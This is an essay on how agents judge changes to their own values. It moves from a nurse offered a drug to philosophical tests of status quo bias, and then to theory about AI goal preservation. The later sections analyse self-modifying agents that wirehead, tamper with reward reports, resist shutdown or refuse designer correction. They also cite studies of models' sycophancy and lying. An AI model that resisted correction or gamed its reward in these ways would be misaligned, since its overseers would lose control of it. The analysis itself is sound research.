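Whatever values are, the nurse may prefer her present level of concern merely because it is her present level. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) proposes a way to detect this status quo bias, which it defines as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. It also reviews evidence that the bias is common. When researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability, 60.2 per cent of those with very reliable supplies chose to keep what they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group was getting. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

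The test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. We ask her whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. If she says yes, she is claiming that the present level is better than the levels on either side, and she needs to explain why. If she can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord reason that when a quantity could take many values, very few of them will be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present value were one.

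Bostrom and Ord's example is intelligence. Many people think that making everyone cleverer would do more harm than good, but hardly anyone wants to make everyone stupider. Bostrom and Ord consider several reasons these people could give for preferring the present level. Evolution might already have adjusted intelligence to the right level, as it presumably has the size of the heart. The burden of making the change might outweigh the benefit, as it might in converting the United States to the metric system. The possible losses might be larger than the possible gains. Or a large change might turn people into somebody else, which wouldn't benefit the people they had been. Bostrom and Ord don't think any of these reasons succeeds for intelligence, though they accept that there would be no point in making everyone four inches taller.

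To apply the test to the nurse, suppose another doctor offers a drug that would make her care somewhat more about strangers. If she accepts it, she isn't attached to her present level of concern. If she refuses, she has to explain why her present level is the best one. She might say that nurses who care more than she does tend to burn out within five years, which would be a good answer if true.

Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive for large changes, because a wide range is more likely than a narrow one to contain a peak. The first drug would remove her concern altogether. Its opposite would be something like being unable to drink her tea while anyone in the city was in pain. If she turns down both, she only has to think that the best amount of concern lies somewhere in between, which isn't suspicious.

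Small changes raise a different problem, because here the quantity that might change is also part of the standard. Suppose the nurse now gives each optional trip from her chair 12 points, and the tiredness costs her the square of the number of trips. Making x trips is then worth 12x − x² to her, which is highest when x is 6. If she gave each trip 8 points she would make four of them, and if she gave each trip 16 points she would make eight. This is how those possibilities look by her present values:

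| Points she would give each trip | Trips she would make | Worth by her present values |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 12 (as now) | 6 | 36 |
| 16 | 8 | 32 |

Caring less and caring more both come out worse because she judges the result by the same values she uses to decide how often to get up. This gives her an answer to Bostrom and Ord, but a nurse who gave each trip 16 points could answer them just as well, and would think six trips too few. Changes in intelligence don't usually raise this difficulty, because how much someone wants a cure for a disease needn't depend on how clever she is.

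The nurse can still fail the test if she falls short of her own standards. Many people think they ought to do more for others than they can bring themselves to do. If the nurse believes she should get up eight times but manages only six, her present values imply that she should welcome a little more concern, and refusing it would look like a bias towards what she is used to.

### The double reversal test

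Bostrom and Ord have a second version for people who answer the first by pointing to the risks or drawbacks of changing. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. Scientists have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the effect, and everybody agrees to use it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will make people cleverer than they ever were. Bostrom and Ord ask whether anyone would then add more poison to prevent this. If not, they argue, raising intelligence would have been good in the first place, because the result is the same.

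The case separates two meanings of the status quo. At first, preserving it means keeping intelligence at its old level, which requires a treatment. Later, it means leaving things alone, which lets intelligence rise. Someone who objected to greater intelligence because of its risks should also object at the later stage, but most people wouldn't.

The nurse can use this to check her refusal to care more. Suppose the noise of a new ventilation system slowly dulls her concern, and she gets a permanent treatment to restore it. Years later the hospital replaces the system. Because the treatment is permanent, her concern is about to rise above its old level. If she wouldn't take anything to prevent that, she should probably have accepted the other doctor's offer.

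For the drug that removes concern, the story has to be reversed. A migraine medicine makes the nurse so anxious about her patients that she can't go home at the end of a shift, so she takes a small, permanent dose of the indifference drug to keep her concern at its old level. Then her migraines stop and she no longer needs the medicine, but without it her concern will fall far below that level. Bostrom and Ord would ask whether she should undo the effect of the indifference drug. If asked before she gives up the medicine, she will say yes, so the test doesn't support the drug. If asked a month later, she may say that she can't see the need. The test assumes that the judge's standards stay the same while the quantity changes, but here her standards change with her concern.

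### What people refuse to change

People often resist moral changes in both directions. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports that Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) found people reluctant to take drugs to improve traits they considered fundamental to the self, above all empathy and kindness. Levine, in *The self is moral*, summarises Strohminger's account of this research as showing that people would decline a pill to improve their moral character because they would feel they were abandoning themselves. Presumably the same people wouldn't take a pill to become crueller either. On the face of it, this is the pattern Bostrom and Ord tell us to be suspicious of.

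Strohminger and Nichols's experiments suggest an explanation. In one, 148 Americans read about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Each participant read one of five versions, in which Jim either is unchanged or loses one capacity. They rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 if nothing else had changed, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his desires or his memories of his life, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

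Another experiment came remarkably close to the nurse's case. Strohminger and Nichols asked 209 Americans to imagine pills that would each permanently remove one trait and leave everything else alone. For 62 traits, participants rated how much a person would change, from 0 per cent (the same person as before) to 100 per cent (completely different). These were the averages for each group of traits:

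| What the pill would alter | Average change |
|---|---|
| Moral traits | 60.7% |
| Personality | 51.8% |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4% |
| Memories | 39.2% |
| Perception | 37.7% |

Empathy for the suffering of others, one of the moral traits, scored 64.3 per cent. Forgetting how to ride a bicycle ranked near the bottom, below needing glasses. Feldman and Wong (2025) report in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged* that they replicated the original findings.

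If people think of a moral change as partly replacing them, it makes sense that they are wary of it, whether it is for better or worse. But the nurse shouldn't infer from these figures that losing her empathy would be bad, because participants were rating the size of a change, and a very large change can be a great improvement. They thought a pill that removed psychopathy would change a person even more than one that removed empathy, at 73.6 per cent, and a pill that stopped someone being a jerk would change them about as much, at 64.0 per cent.

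The two judgements aren't fully independent either. Molouki and colleagues found that people consider a change more drastic when they don't want it. So if the nurse says that the drug would be bad and that she would no longer be herself, she may be giving the same reason twice, since her feeling that the indifferent nurse is a stranger could come partly from disapproving of that nurse.

### Keeping what one already values

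Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, offers a principled reason for such reluctance. Cohen, a socialist, defends a conservatism that has little to do with party politics. He openly calls it a bias, one that favours keeping something valuable even when one could replace it with something more valuable. A review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes the bias as "non-absolute", so a large enough gain can presumably outweigh it.

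Cohen distinguishes valuing a thing for the amount of value in it from valuing it as the particular thing it is. A man who loves an old oak as that particular tree wouldn't want it felled just because a prettier one could replace it. People also value things because of their own connection with them, as he might if his mother had planted the oak. Cohen adds, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to their wishes.

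The nurse can refuse the original drug without Cohen's argument, because she rates it at 20, against 80 for staying as she is. His argument would help her refuse a better drug. Suppose one would replace her concern for strangers with a passion for medical research, and she expects that her research would relieve more pain than her work on the ward could. She might rate this change at 85, even by her present values, and still not want it. Bostrom and Ord would suspect her of status quo bias. On Cohen's view, she could admit that the new passion would do more good and still reasonably keep her present concern, provided that the difference wasn't too great.

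Philosophers disagree about why the existing thing should have this advantage. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, separates existential, attitudinal and object-affecting versions of the view, finds problems with the first two and thinks the object-affecting version can solve them. If the nurse's reason to keep her concern comes from her attitude to it, the drug will remove the reason along with the concern. If the reason comes from what destruction does to the valuable thing, it doesn't depend on her continuing to feel the concern, but it is less clear that one can wrong or harm a disposition to get out of a chair.

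Cohen's principle also protects only what is actually valuable. A man who despises foreigners can't use it to defend his contempt, no matter how long he has had it or how strongly he feels that it makes him who he is. The principle gives the nurse a reason to keep a good value rather than adopt a slightly better one, but she has to establish by some other means that her value is good, since the man would also say that his contempt is valuable.

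### Approval that the change produces

The 90 has a similar defect. The indifference drug would leave the nurse content whether or not she was right to take it, just as Harman's drug keeps people happy with terrible choices. Since she would be content either way, observing her contentment should not change her confidence that she was right, by the same arithmetic that applied to her present values.

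Jon Elster described a more ordinary version in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference. Without meaning to, a person comes to want only what she can get. If we took the fox at his word, we would conclude that keeping him away from the grapes did him no harm. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning by experience what one likes.

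The drug isn't quite a case of sour grapes, since the nurse would choose it knowingly. Her present concern is a better candidate. She has worked nights since she was nineteen, at first because she needed the money, and someone who has to get out of her chair anyway has a strong incentive to decide that doing so is noble. Elster suggests that a preference someone has merely adapted to her circumstances should tend to reverse when they change, while one she has learned should survive. The doctor's offer is such a change. For the first time, the nurse could keep her job and sleep soundly through the groaning, and she still doesn't want to. This suggests that her concern is not merely an adaptation to her job.

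This shows only that she isn't reconciling herself to a bad situation. Her upbringing may have produced the concern in some other way that had equally little to do with whether it was good to have. Carlsmith considers the idea that we should distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its content, such as an orator who could talk people into anything. He notes that this would also count against loving one's home town, because a person who had grown up in a different town would have loved that one instead. Harman's teenage mother would have loved whichever child she had, and hardly anyone thinks this discredits her love.

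### How the change comes about

Perhaps the nurse should consider how her values would change rather than compare the values she has before and after. Someone might lose her concern through an argument, years on a hard ward or a drug, and end up with exactly the same indifference in each case, yet these ways of losing it seem very different.

Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, lays the groundwork for such a test by distinguishing several kinds of value change. A person can replace a value, as when Anna changes her mind about the moral standing of animals and gives up meat. Someone who values courage can come to value compassion as well. A person can also refine a value, as Clara does when she goes from thinking that honesty means not saying false things to thinking that it also rules out misleading people in other ways. Ammann argues that changes like these are unavoidable, because nobody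 starts life with an attitude to everything they will encounter.

She then proposes that whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to it and slowly comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz, and the cult uses drugs and psychological pressure until she loves it too. We can object to what happened to Elsa without having any opinion about jazz. Ammann explains that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point, while Elsa largely couldn't. Finley's case falls in between. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a website keeps recommending videos about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley hadn't set out to learn anything, and the company running the site wanted Finley's attention more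 than it wanted to broaden anyone's taste.

An argument usually does well by this standard. If a friend tries to persuade the nurse that she should care less, she can ask for his evidence, look for holes in his reasoning and change the subject. Years on the ward are harder to classify. She may learn a fact about her patients, that some groan from habit, while the noise also wears her down without teaching her anything about them. She might not be able to tell how much of her new calm came from each.

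Ammann's test includes both choosing a change and being able to steer it, and the drug meets only the first condition. The nurse would choose it freely and with an accurate forecast, which most parents lack, but after swallowing it she would have no further say. One reader of Ammann's proposal compared such cases to a rope bridge that isn't safe to stop on, and suggested that a person could sensibly agree to cross it without being able to turn back. Ammann acknowledged that this point had merit. She also accepts that insisting on legitimacy will sometimes mean losing a good change, and says she would generally be against pressing a button that would make everyone in the world peaceful.

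The test is less circular than asking whether the nurse approves of the result. The drug would remove one concern and leave her other opinions alone, including those about coercion. So the nurse before the drug and the nurse after it could agree that a doctor who slipped it into her tea had wronged her, although they would disagree about whether to thank him. The test works best when, as here, the change leaves intact the values that the test relies on. It works less well for Elsa, because an effective cult would also have taught her that its methods were kind.

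Even then, it doesn't determine what the nurse should become. A callous man might turn kind after a blow to the head, a change he neither chose nor could have stopped, and few people would want a surgeon to change him back. A person can also lose her concern for others through a process that looks respectable. If the doctor gave the nurse Carlsmith's novel instead of the drug, she could read it at her own pace, write objections in the margins and close it whenever she liked, but by the last few chapters she might no longer want to object or stop reading.

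## How artificial agents would evaluate changes to their own goals

The designers of an artificial agent can settle in advance which values it will use to judge a change to its goals, whereas a person has to work this out for herself. If they give the agent a goal in the form of a utility function, they also have to specify how it totals utility over time, including any period in which it would have a different utility function. Two agents with the same goal but different rules for this total can therefore respond in opposite ways to the same chance to change that goal.

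### Why an agent would protect its goal

The best-known argument that artificial agents would refuse to change their own goals comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*. He expects a system that pursues goals to model and improve its own workings, and in doing so to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function. Suppose the function counts paperclips. If it were changed to count staples, the system would make staples instead, and the world would contain fewer paperclips. Because the system currently ranks futures by their paperclips, it ranks this one low and avoids the change, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill.

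The same reasoning applies to most other goals, so Omohundro predicts that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions and whatever they use to measure how well they are doing. He calls this tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Instrumental succession* notes that some critics object to his use of "drive", "want" and "try" because these words suggest human motives. But the argument relies only on how the system ranks futures.

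Omohundro says "almost all" because he recognises exceptions. Blackmail may create one. An agent that gives in to threats will attract more of them, so it might get more of what it now wants by changing its utility function to count giving in as a disaster, provided that blackmailers could see the change.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* sets two conditions for the argument. The agent must care only about maximising its present utility function, and it must be intelligent enough to predict that an action would alter that function. So an agent might fail to protect its goal because it judges the future by another function, or because it doesn't foresee what the change would do.

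### Three ways of adding up the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what would happen in each case. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it chooses an action, the environment responds, and a utility function gives the result a score between 0 and 1. Later scores count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is:

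score now + γ × next score + γ² × the score after that + …

If every score were 1, the total would be 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so no future can be worth more than that. Each action also has a second part, which sets the agent's policy or utility function for the next step. The agent can leave these unchanged, but Everitt and colleagues assume it could make any change at any time.

To calculate the total, the agent needs a utility function to score the later steps and a policy to predict the later actions. In each case it could use the one it has now or the one it will have by then. Let u and π be its present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the later ones. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which in simplified notation maximise these quantities:

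Hedonistic: E[Σ γᵏ × u′(hₖ)], if π chooses the actions

Ignorant: E[Σ γᵏ × u(hₖ)], if π chooses the actions

Realistic: E[Σ γᵏ × u(hₖ)], if π′ chooses the actions

Here hₖ is everything that has happened by the k-th step from now, Σ adds up all the steps, and E takes the average over everything the agent thinks might happen. The hedonistic agent would behave in much the same way if it used π′, because its distinguishing feature is that it uses its later utility function to score what happens.

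The nurse would be hedonistic if she judged life on the drug by how she would rate it once she was taking it. She would be ignorant if she judged it by her present values but assumed she would still get up for the man in the end bed. She would be realistic if she judged it by her present values and expected to stay in her chair, which is the present-values rule combined with a correct forecast.

### A chess player that can rewrite its goal

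Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its designers reward it for winning and expect it to look for good moves. But the interface has a bug, and the agent finds a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose each game is one step, a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and γ is 0.9. The most any future can be worth is then 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10. With its current goal, the agent wins 60 per cent of its games, so its future is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If it switched to the new goal, it would have no reason to prefer one move to another and would win only 10 per cent. That future is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 by the original goal, but 10 by the new one.

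| Agent | Goal that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of switching | Value of not switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Either | 10 | 6 | Switch |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 | No preference |
| Realistic | Present | Later | 1 | 6 | Refuse |

Everitt and colleagues prove a general theorem about each row. For the hedonistic agent, they prove in Theorem 14 that adopting a utility function that scores everything 1 is optimal in every situation, whatever else the agent does at the same time. No step can score more than 1, so no total can exceed 1 ÷ (1 − γ), and the new function guarantees that total. Only a chess player that was certain to win every game would have nothing to gain by switching. An agent that can write its own utility function can make itself even easier to please than the nurse would be on the towel-folding drug.

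After the switch, the agent has no reason to play well, but it may have a reason to stop anyone from restoring the old function. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to collect more scores of 1. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent could be hard to stop, though they also think it might not care whether anyone shut it down, and they don't determine which would happen.

An ignorant agent values two policies equally if they differ only in a modification the agent makes to itself (Theorem 15). It expects its current policy to keep choosing its actions either way, and its utility function assigns no value to the modification itself. It therefore has no reason to make the modification or avoid it, and might just as easily damage its own circuits. Even an agent with an accurate model of itself could make this mistake if its designers had left the effects of self-modification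 out of its value calculation.

Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will later adopt only policies that choose actions just as good by its original utility function. Suppose the agent considers a successor policy that would play worse after one of its opponent's possible replies. The agent gives every possible reply some probability, so switching would lower its expected utility compared with keeping its original policy. An agent that chooses optimally will therefore reject the successor. Its policy at the next step is then also optimal, and the same argument applies at each later step.

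This doesn't rule out every modification. A realistic agent could rewrite its code to run faster, for example, as long as it kept choosing equally good moves. It could also adopt a successor that would play terribly from positions it will never reach. But its designers wouldn't need to penalise self-modification, which is useful because a penalty that allowed only the harmless changes might be hard to write.

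Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the original utility function, which is exactly what a realistic agent maximises, so they admit that its good performance is nearly a tautology. Bill Hibbard had already shown that such an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues also prove, in Theorem 16, that none of its optimal policies will make a harmful modification, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

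The theorem also applies only to the goal as the designers wrote it. They wanted the chess player to win games, but its utility function counts the rewards it receives. A realistic agent wouldn't change that function, but it might tamper with the chess program to make it report a win after every move. Everitt and colleagues note that their result doesn't cover this possibility.

### When the forecast is wrong

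Suppose the realistic chess player has seen earlier versions of itself improve when somebody simplified their code. It concludes that a version with the simplest possible goal would win 70 per cent of its games. By its present goal, switching now seems worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is more than 6, so it types the command. After the switch, it wins only 10 per cent of its games, so its future is worth 1.

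The agent evaluated the change by the right goal but still chose badly by that goal. Judging a change by present goals protects them only as well as the agent can predict what the change will do. The mistake is also unusually hard to undo. If the agent had misjudged an opening, it could have tried another in the next game, but after the change it scores 1 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to restore the old goal.

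An agent that knew its forecast might be wrong would be more careful. If it assigned probability p to winning 70 per cent and 1 − p to winning 10 per cent, switching would be worth 7p + (1 − p), which exceeds 6 only if p is more than five-sixths.

Projection bias wouldn't cause this mistake. An agent with a bias of 0.4 would expect its modified self to win 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 per cent of games, and it would still refuse the change. With a bias of 1, it would expect to go on winning 60 per cent, so it would be indifferent, like the ignorant agent. It would accept the change only if it thought its modified self would play better than it does now.

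Everitt and colleagues rule out this kind of error by assuming that when the agent modifies itself by picking a new policy, it knows how that policy would respond in every situation. They say an important next step is to replace this assumption with a general ability to learn about the consequences of self-modification. How well current language models can predict their own behaviour after a modification is a question for experiments.

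### Small errors that grow

In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) used the same model but made the agent slightly imperfect. It might sometimes choose an action that isn't quite the best. It might also have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about its environment or the wrong discount factor. They then asked how much value the agent could lose in the worst case.

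The answer depends on the type of error. If the agent's choices can fall short of the best by up to ε, then the value it could lose from step t onwards is:

the smaller of ε ÷ γᵗ⁻¹ and 1 ÷ (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and ε at only 0.1, the possible loss grows like this, out of a maximum of 10:

| Step | Possible loss from then on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 2.12 |
| 40 | 6.09 |
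| 45 | 10 |

This happens because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, a point lost at step 40 counts for only 0.9³⁹, or about 0.016. A modification that will lose about 6 points from step 40 onwards therefore lowers the present total by only 0.1, and an agent that allows itself errors of this size might accept it. If the same agent couldn't modify itself, its choices at step 40 would still be within 0.1 of the best. But an agent that has modified itself may have replaced the part that kept its errors small. The more heavily it discounts the future, the faster the possible loss grows.

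Errors in what the agent knows don't build up in this way. An agent that has slightly wrong beliefs but reasons perfectly from them will never adopt a successor that it expects to do worse. It can lose no more than it would if it couldn't modify itself. Tětek and colleagues conclude that self-modification seems less dangerous for such agents.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a loss can be large without growing. Their formula for wrong beliefs is 2 ÷ (1 − γ) − 2 ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε)). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, this gives a worst case of about 1.7 points. With ε at 0.1, it gives about 9.5, nearly everything the agent could have had. (An ε of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for beliefs as for choices, so we can't compare these figures directly with the table.)

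The chess player's forecast of 70 per cent probably doesn't count as a wrong belief in this model, because Tětek and colleagues count only beliefs about the environment. Like Everitt and colleagues, they let the agent pick its next policy knowing what that policy is. An agent that misjudges its modified self will therefore appear to have made a bad choice, and errors of that kind can grow.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that real agents needn't do so badly. Their analysis also assumes that nobody can correct the agent. If the agent allowed it, an engineer who noticed at step 20 that it was playing oddly could prevent most of the damage.

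### Refusing correction

Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers got the original utility function wrong and wanted to change it, a realistic agent would resist for the same reason it didn't type the command.

Suppose the designers built the chess player for a children's club. They rewarded it for winning, but they wanted the children to have close games and keep coming back. They now propose a new utility function under which it would win only 30 per cent of its games. Judged by its current goal, accepting the correction is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and refusing it is worth 6. The agent would even forfeit its next six games to prevent the correction, because the games after those would be worth 0.9⁶ × 6, or about 3.2, which is still more than 3.

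The agent may know that its designers made a mistake, but the children's enjoyment isn't in its utility function, so this knowledge doesn't change how it compares 3 with 6. When Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent's modifications are safe, they assume that the original function captures what its designers want.

The nurse is better placed to accept correction because she can use one of her values to correct another, as she did with her favouritism towards elderly men. The chess player's utility function already includes everything it cares about, so although it could find out that it was bad at winning, it has no other value by which to judge that winning was the wrong goal.

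Everitt and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents that are supposed to learn their goals gradually. If learning works by changing the utility function, a realistic agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Similarly, an agent designed to try unfamiliar actions occasionally may remove that habit, because experimenting usually gives worse results in the short run.

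Designers could avoid the first problem by giving the chess player a fixed goal of doing what they want and having it treat their complaints as evidence of what that is. A correction would then change its beliefs but not its goal, as reading the trial did for the nurse. A realistic agent would have no reason to resist information that helped it do better by its own goal. But the designers would still have to define "what we want" correctly the first time, because the agent would resist any later attempt to change that definition. In 2020, Tětek and colleagues wrote that the problem of making powerful systems reliably correctable was far from solved.

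### The timing problem

The theorem about realistic agents describes what an agent will do if it judges the whole future by its present utility function. It doesn't show that a rational agent has to judge the future that way. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon its goal without being irrational.

Southan and colleagues challenge the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means, such as staying in existence and keeping one's goals, are useful for almost any goal. On this view, we can expect a superintelligent system to pursue them even if we don't know what it ultimately wants. Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). They think that supporters of the thesis can rely only on means-rationality.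 So although Gandhi might refuse the pill because he believes that murder is wrong, supporters can't assume that an unknown machine has beliefs of that kind about its goal.

In a slightly simplified example from Southan and colleagues, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button and spends the next day doing something else. They conclude that she was never means-irrational, because she painted while she had the goal, and after losing it she wasn't neglecting the means to anything she wanted.

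The obvious reply is that she was irrational on the first day, when she decided not to press the button. She wanted the wall to be blue and knew it wouldn't be unless she kept wanting it. If she had thrown away the rest of her paint that evening, everyone would agree that she had acted against her own goal, even though this wouldn't have affected the wall until the morning.

Southan and colleagues accept that throwing away the paint would normally be irrational, because Marian would wake up wanting a blue wall and be unable to produce one. They think giving up the goal is different, because there would be no time when she had the goal and failed to achieve it. Their critics answer that means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to its goal while it has the goal, whether or not it would later fail while still having it. They count keeping the goal as one of those means.

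I think the disagreement depends on what kind of goal Marian has. If she wants a blue wall only if she still wants one tomorrow, as Parfit's swimmer wants her moonlit swim, then Southan and colleagues are right about her. In another of their examples, Ronya gives up her goal of eating any cake she is offered and then turns down a slice, and it is hard to see what she has lost. But the nurse's concern for the man in the end bed does not depend on her continuing to have it. If she let it lapse, she would be acting against something she wanted at the time, whatever she wanted afterwards.

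A second reply is that the argument describes only agents that don't look ahead. Suppose the chess player has two moves that would each win today's game, and one of them also triggers the command that changes its goal. An agent that counts only today's game will be indifferent between them, but one that counts all its future games will prefer the move that leaves its goal unchanged, because the other would forfeit most of its later wins. Southan has answered that the argument doesn't assume a short-sighted agent, since an agent could look arbitrarily far ahead and still not regard the games it will lose after giving up the goal as its own failures.

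Such an agent would not be realistic in the sense of Everitt and colleagues. The realistic agent scores every later game by its present goal, even if it will no longer have that goal when it plays. For that agent, abandoning the goal means choosing 1 over 6 when it decides, and it won't do this however philosophers define irrationality. The timing problem therefore challenges the assumption that any agent with a goal must be realistic about it, but not Theorem 16 itself.

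That makes Omohundro's prediction depend more on how people build these systems. There are practical reasons to expect something close to realistic agents. For example, a company that wants a machine to manage a two-year construction project will not be satisfied with one that stops pursuing that goal partway through. But this reason depends on what customers want, so it gives us little basis for predicting the behavior of a machine when we know only that it is intelligent. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin maintains that the general argument also needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the argument.

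### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how likely an agent would be to keep its desires if we knew nothing about them. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. We have no reason to expect her to like any one outcome more than another, and we learn nothing about the rest from knowing how much she likes one. If she faces a single choice between two options, she is equally likely to prefer either.

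Keeping her desires is different because it affects a later choice. In Gallow's example, Sia first decides whether to change her desires and then chooses between two prizes, a and b. If she changes, she will certainly choose a. If she cares only about the prize, she never has a reason to change. Half the time she will already prefer a, so changing will make no difference to her. The other half of the time she will prefer b and will want to keep her desires so that she chooses it.

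Gallow then allows that the agent might also like or dislike the change itself. There are now three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever of the first two she prefers. Gallow shows that the agent is more than 50 per cent likely to keep her desires. If the strengths of her desires for the three outcomes all come from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be her favourite, so the chance is two in three. With nine prizes instead of two, the chance would be nine in ten.

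He also gives a case in which Sia should let her goal change. Her only goal is to push the left-hand button as many times as possible, but each time she pushes it, her goal changes to pushing the right-hand button. Pushing the right-hand button changes her goal back. If she refused to let her goal change, she would never push the left-hand button, whereas if she accepts the changes, she can push it five times in every ten pushes.

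Gallow thinks that keeping one's desires is the most plausible of the means that supporters of instrumental convergence propose. He finds no general tendency for Sia to seek resources or protect her own life. He is cautious about how much the result shows because he cannot say how often a real system would face a choice like the one with the prizes. "More likely than not" is also a much weaker claim than Omohundro's "almost all". Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that Sia's desires are random, though he allows that training her for a task would be more likely to produce a desire to do that task.

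Gallow's result doesn't refute Southan and colleagues. Sia judges all three outcomes by the desires she has before the change, even the outcome in which she no longer has them, and the timing problem casts doubt on whether rationality requires this. But Gallow does show that an agent that compares outcomes this way will lean towards keeping its desires, even if we know nothing about them and the agent has no special attachment to staying the same.

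Sia also knows exactly which prize she would choose after the change. Suppose instead that she thought her changed self was equally likely to choose either. If her desires follow the same bell curve for every outcome, her chance of keeping them rises from about 67 to about 70 per cent. Changing has to look very good to beat the better of the two prizes she could choose for herself, and averaging two outcomes makes an extremely good result less likely. An agent that knows it can't predict its changed self will therefore be a little more inclined to stay as it is. The chess player that forecast 70 per cent lacked this extra inclination because it thought it knew how its changed self would play.

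## What language models can predict about their own changed behaviour

The chess player typed the command because it expected its modified self to win 70 per cent of its games. Researchers can check whether real systems make mistakes like this by asking a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) how it will behave, and then observing what it does. They can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to alter its behaviour.

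A model might be able to predict how it behaves now, describe its behaviour correctly after training has changed it, or forecast what some training would do before it happens. The nurse can say how often she gets up on an ordinary night, and after five days on the drug she could count again and report the new number. She could get both reports right and still be unable to forecast the drug's effect, which she needs to do when the doctor makes his offer. A realistic agent needs a forecast too, because it judges a change by what its changed self would do. So only forecasting bears directly on whether a model could sensibly accept or refuse a new goal.

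### Predicting present behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their own replies without writing the replies first. For example, a model that would complete "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" should answer "u" when asked for the second character of its reply. They also asked models whether the next number they gave in a sequence would be even, and whether their business advice would favour making more money.

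Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on sets of prompts that were not in its training.

GPT-4o might have learned to predict its own behaviour from the training examples alone, as another model could. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained other models on examples of a model's behaviour and compared their predictions with the model's own. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, which is generally more capable, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at about 35 per cent. When both models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o was correct 49.4 per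 cent of the time and Llama 36.6 per cent. The researchers concluded that each model had some access to facts about itself that its training examples didn't supply. They suspect that a model works out its reply internally and then reads off the second character.

That would also explain some of the failures. The models couldn't predict the main character's name in a story they would write, and a story is probably too long to work out in advance. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer after somebody asked, "Are you sure?" GPT-4o predicted this slightly better, at 76.5 per cent against Llama's 74.5.

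In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) concentrated on tendencies related to values. Their nine evaluations included tests of lying under pressure, breaking company policy and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. For sycophancy, they measured how often each of twelve models abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and compared the rate for each subject with the model's own prediction. One version of Llama predicted a rate of 0 per cent for every subject.

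Averaged over the evaluations, these were the correlations between various predictions and what a model did:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
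| Other models' answers about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| How other models behaved | 0.53 |

Seeing the test questions helped models predict their own changed behaviour. A model's answers about itself fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27), so being the model in question didn't help. More advanced models were no better at predicting their own behaviour, though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

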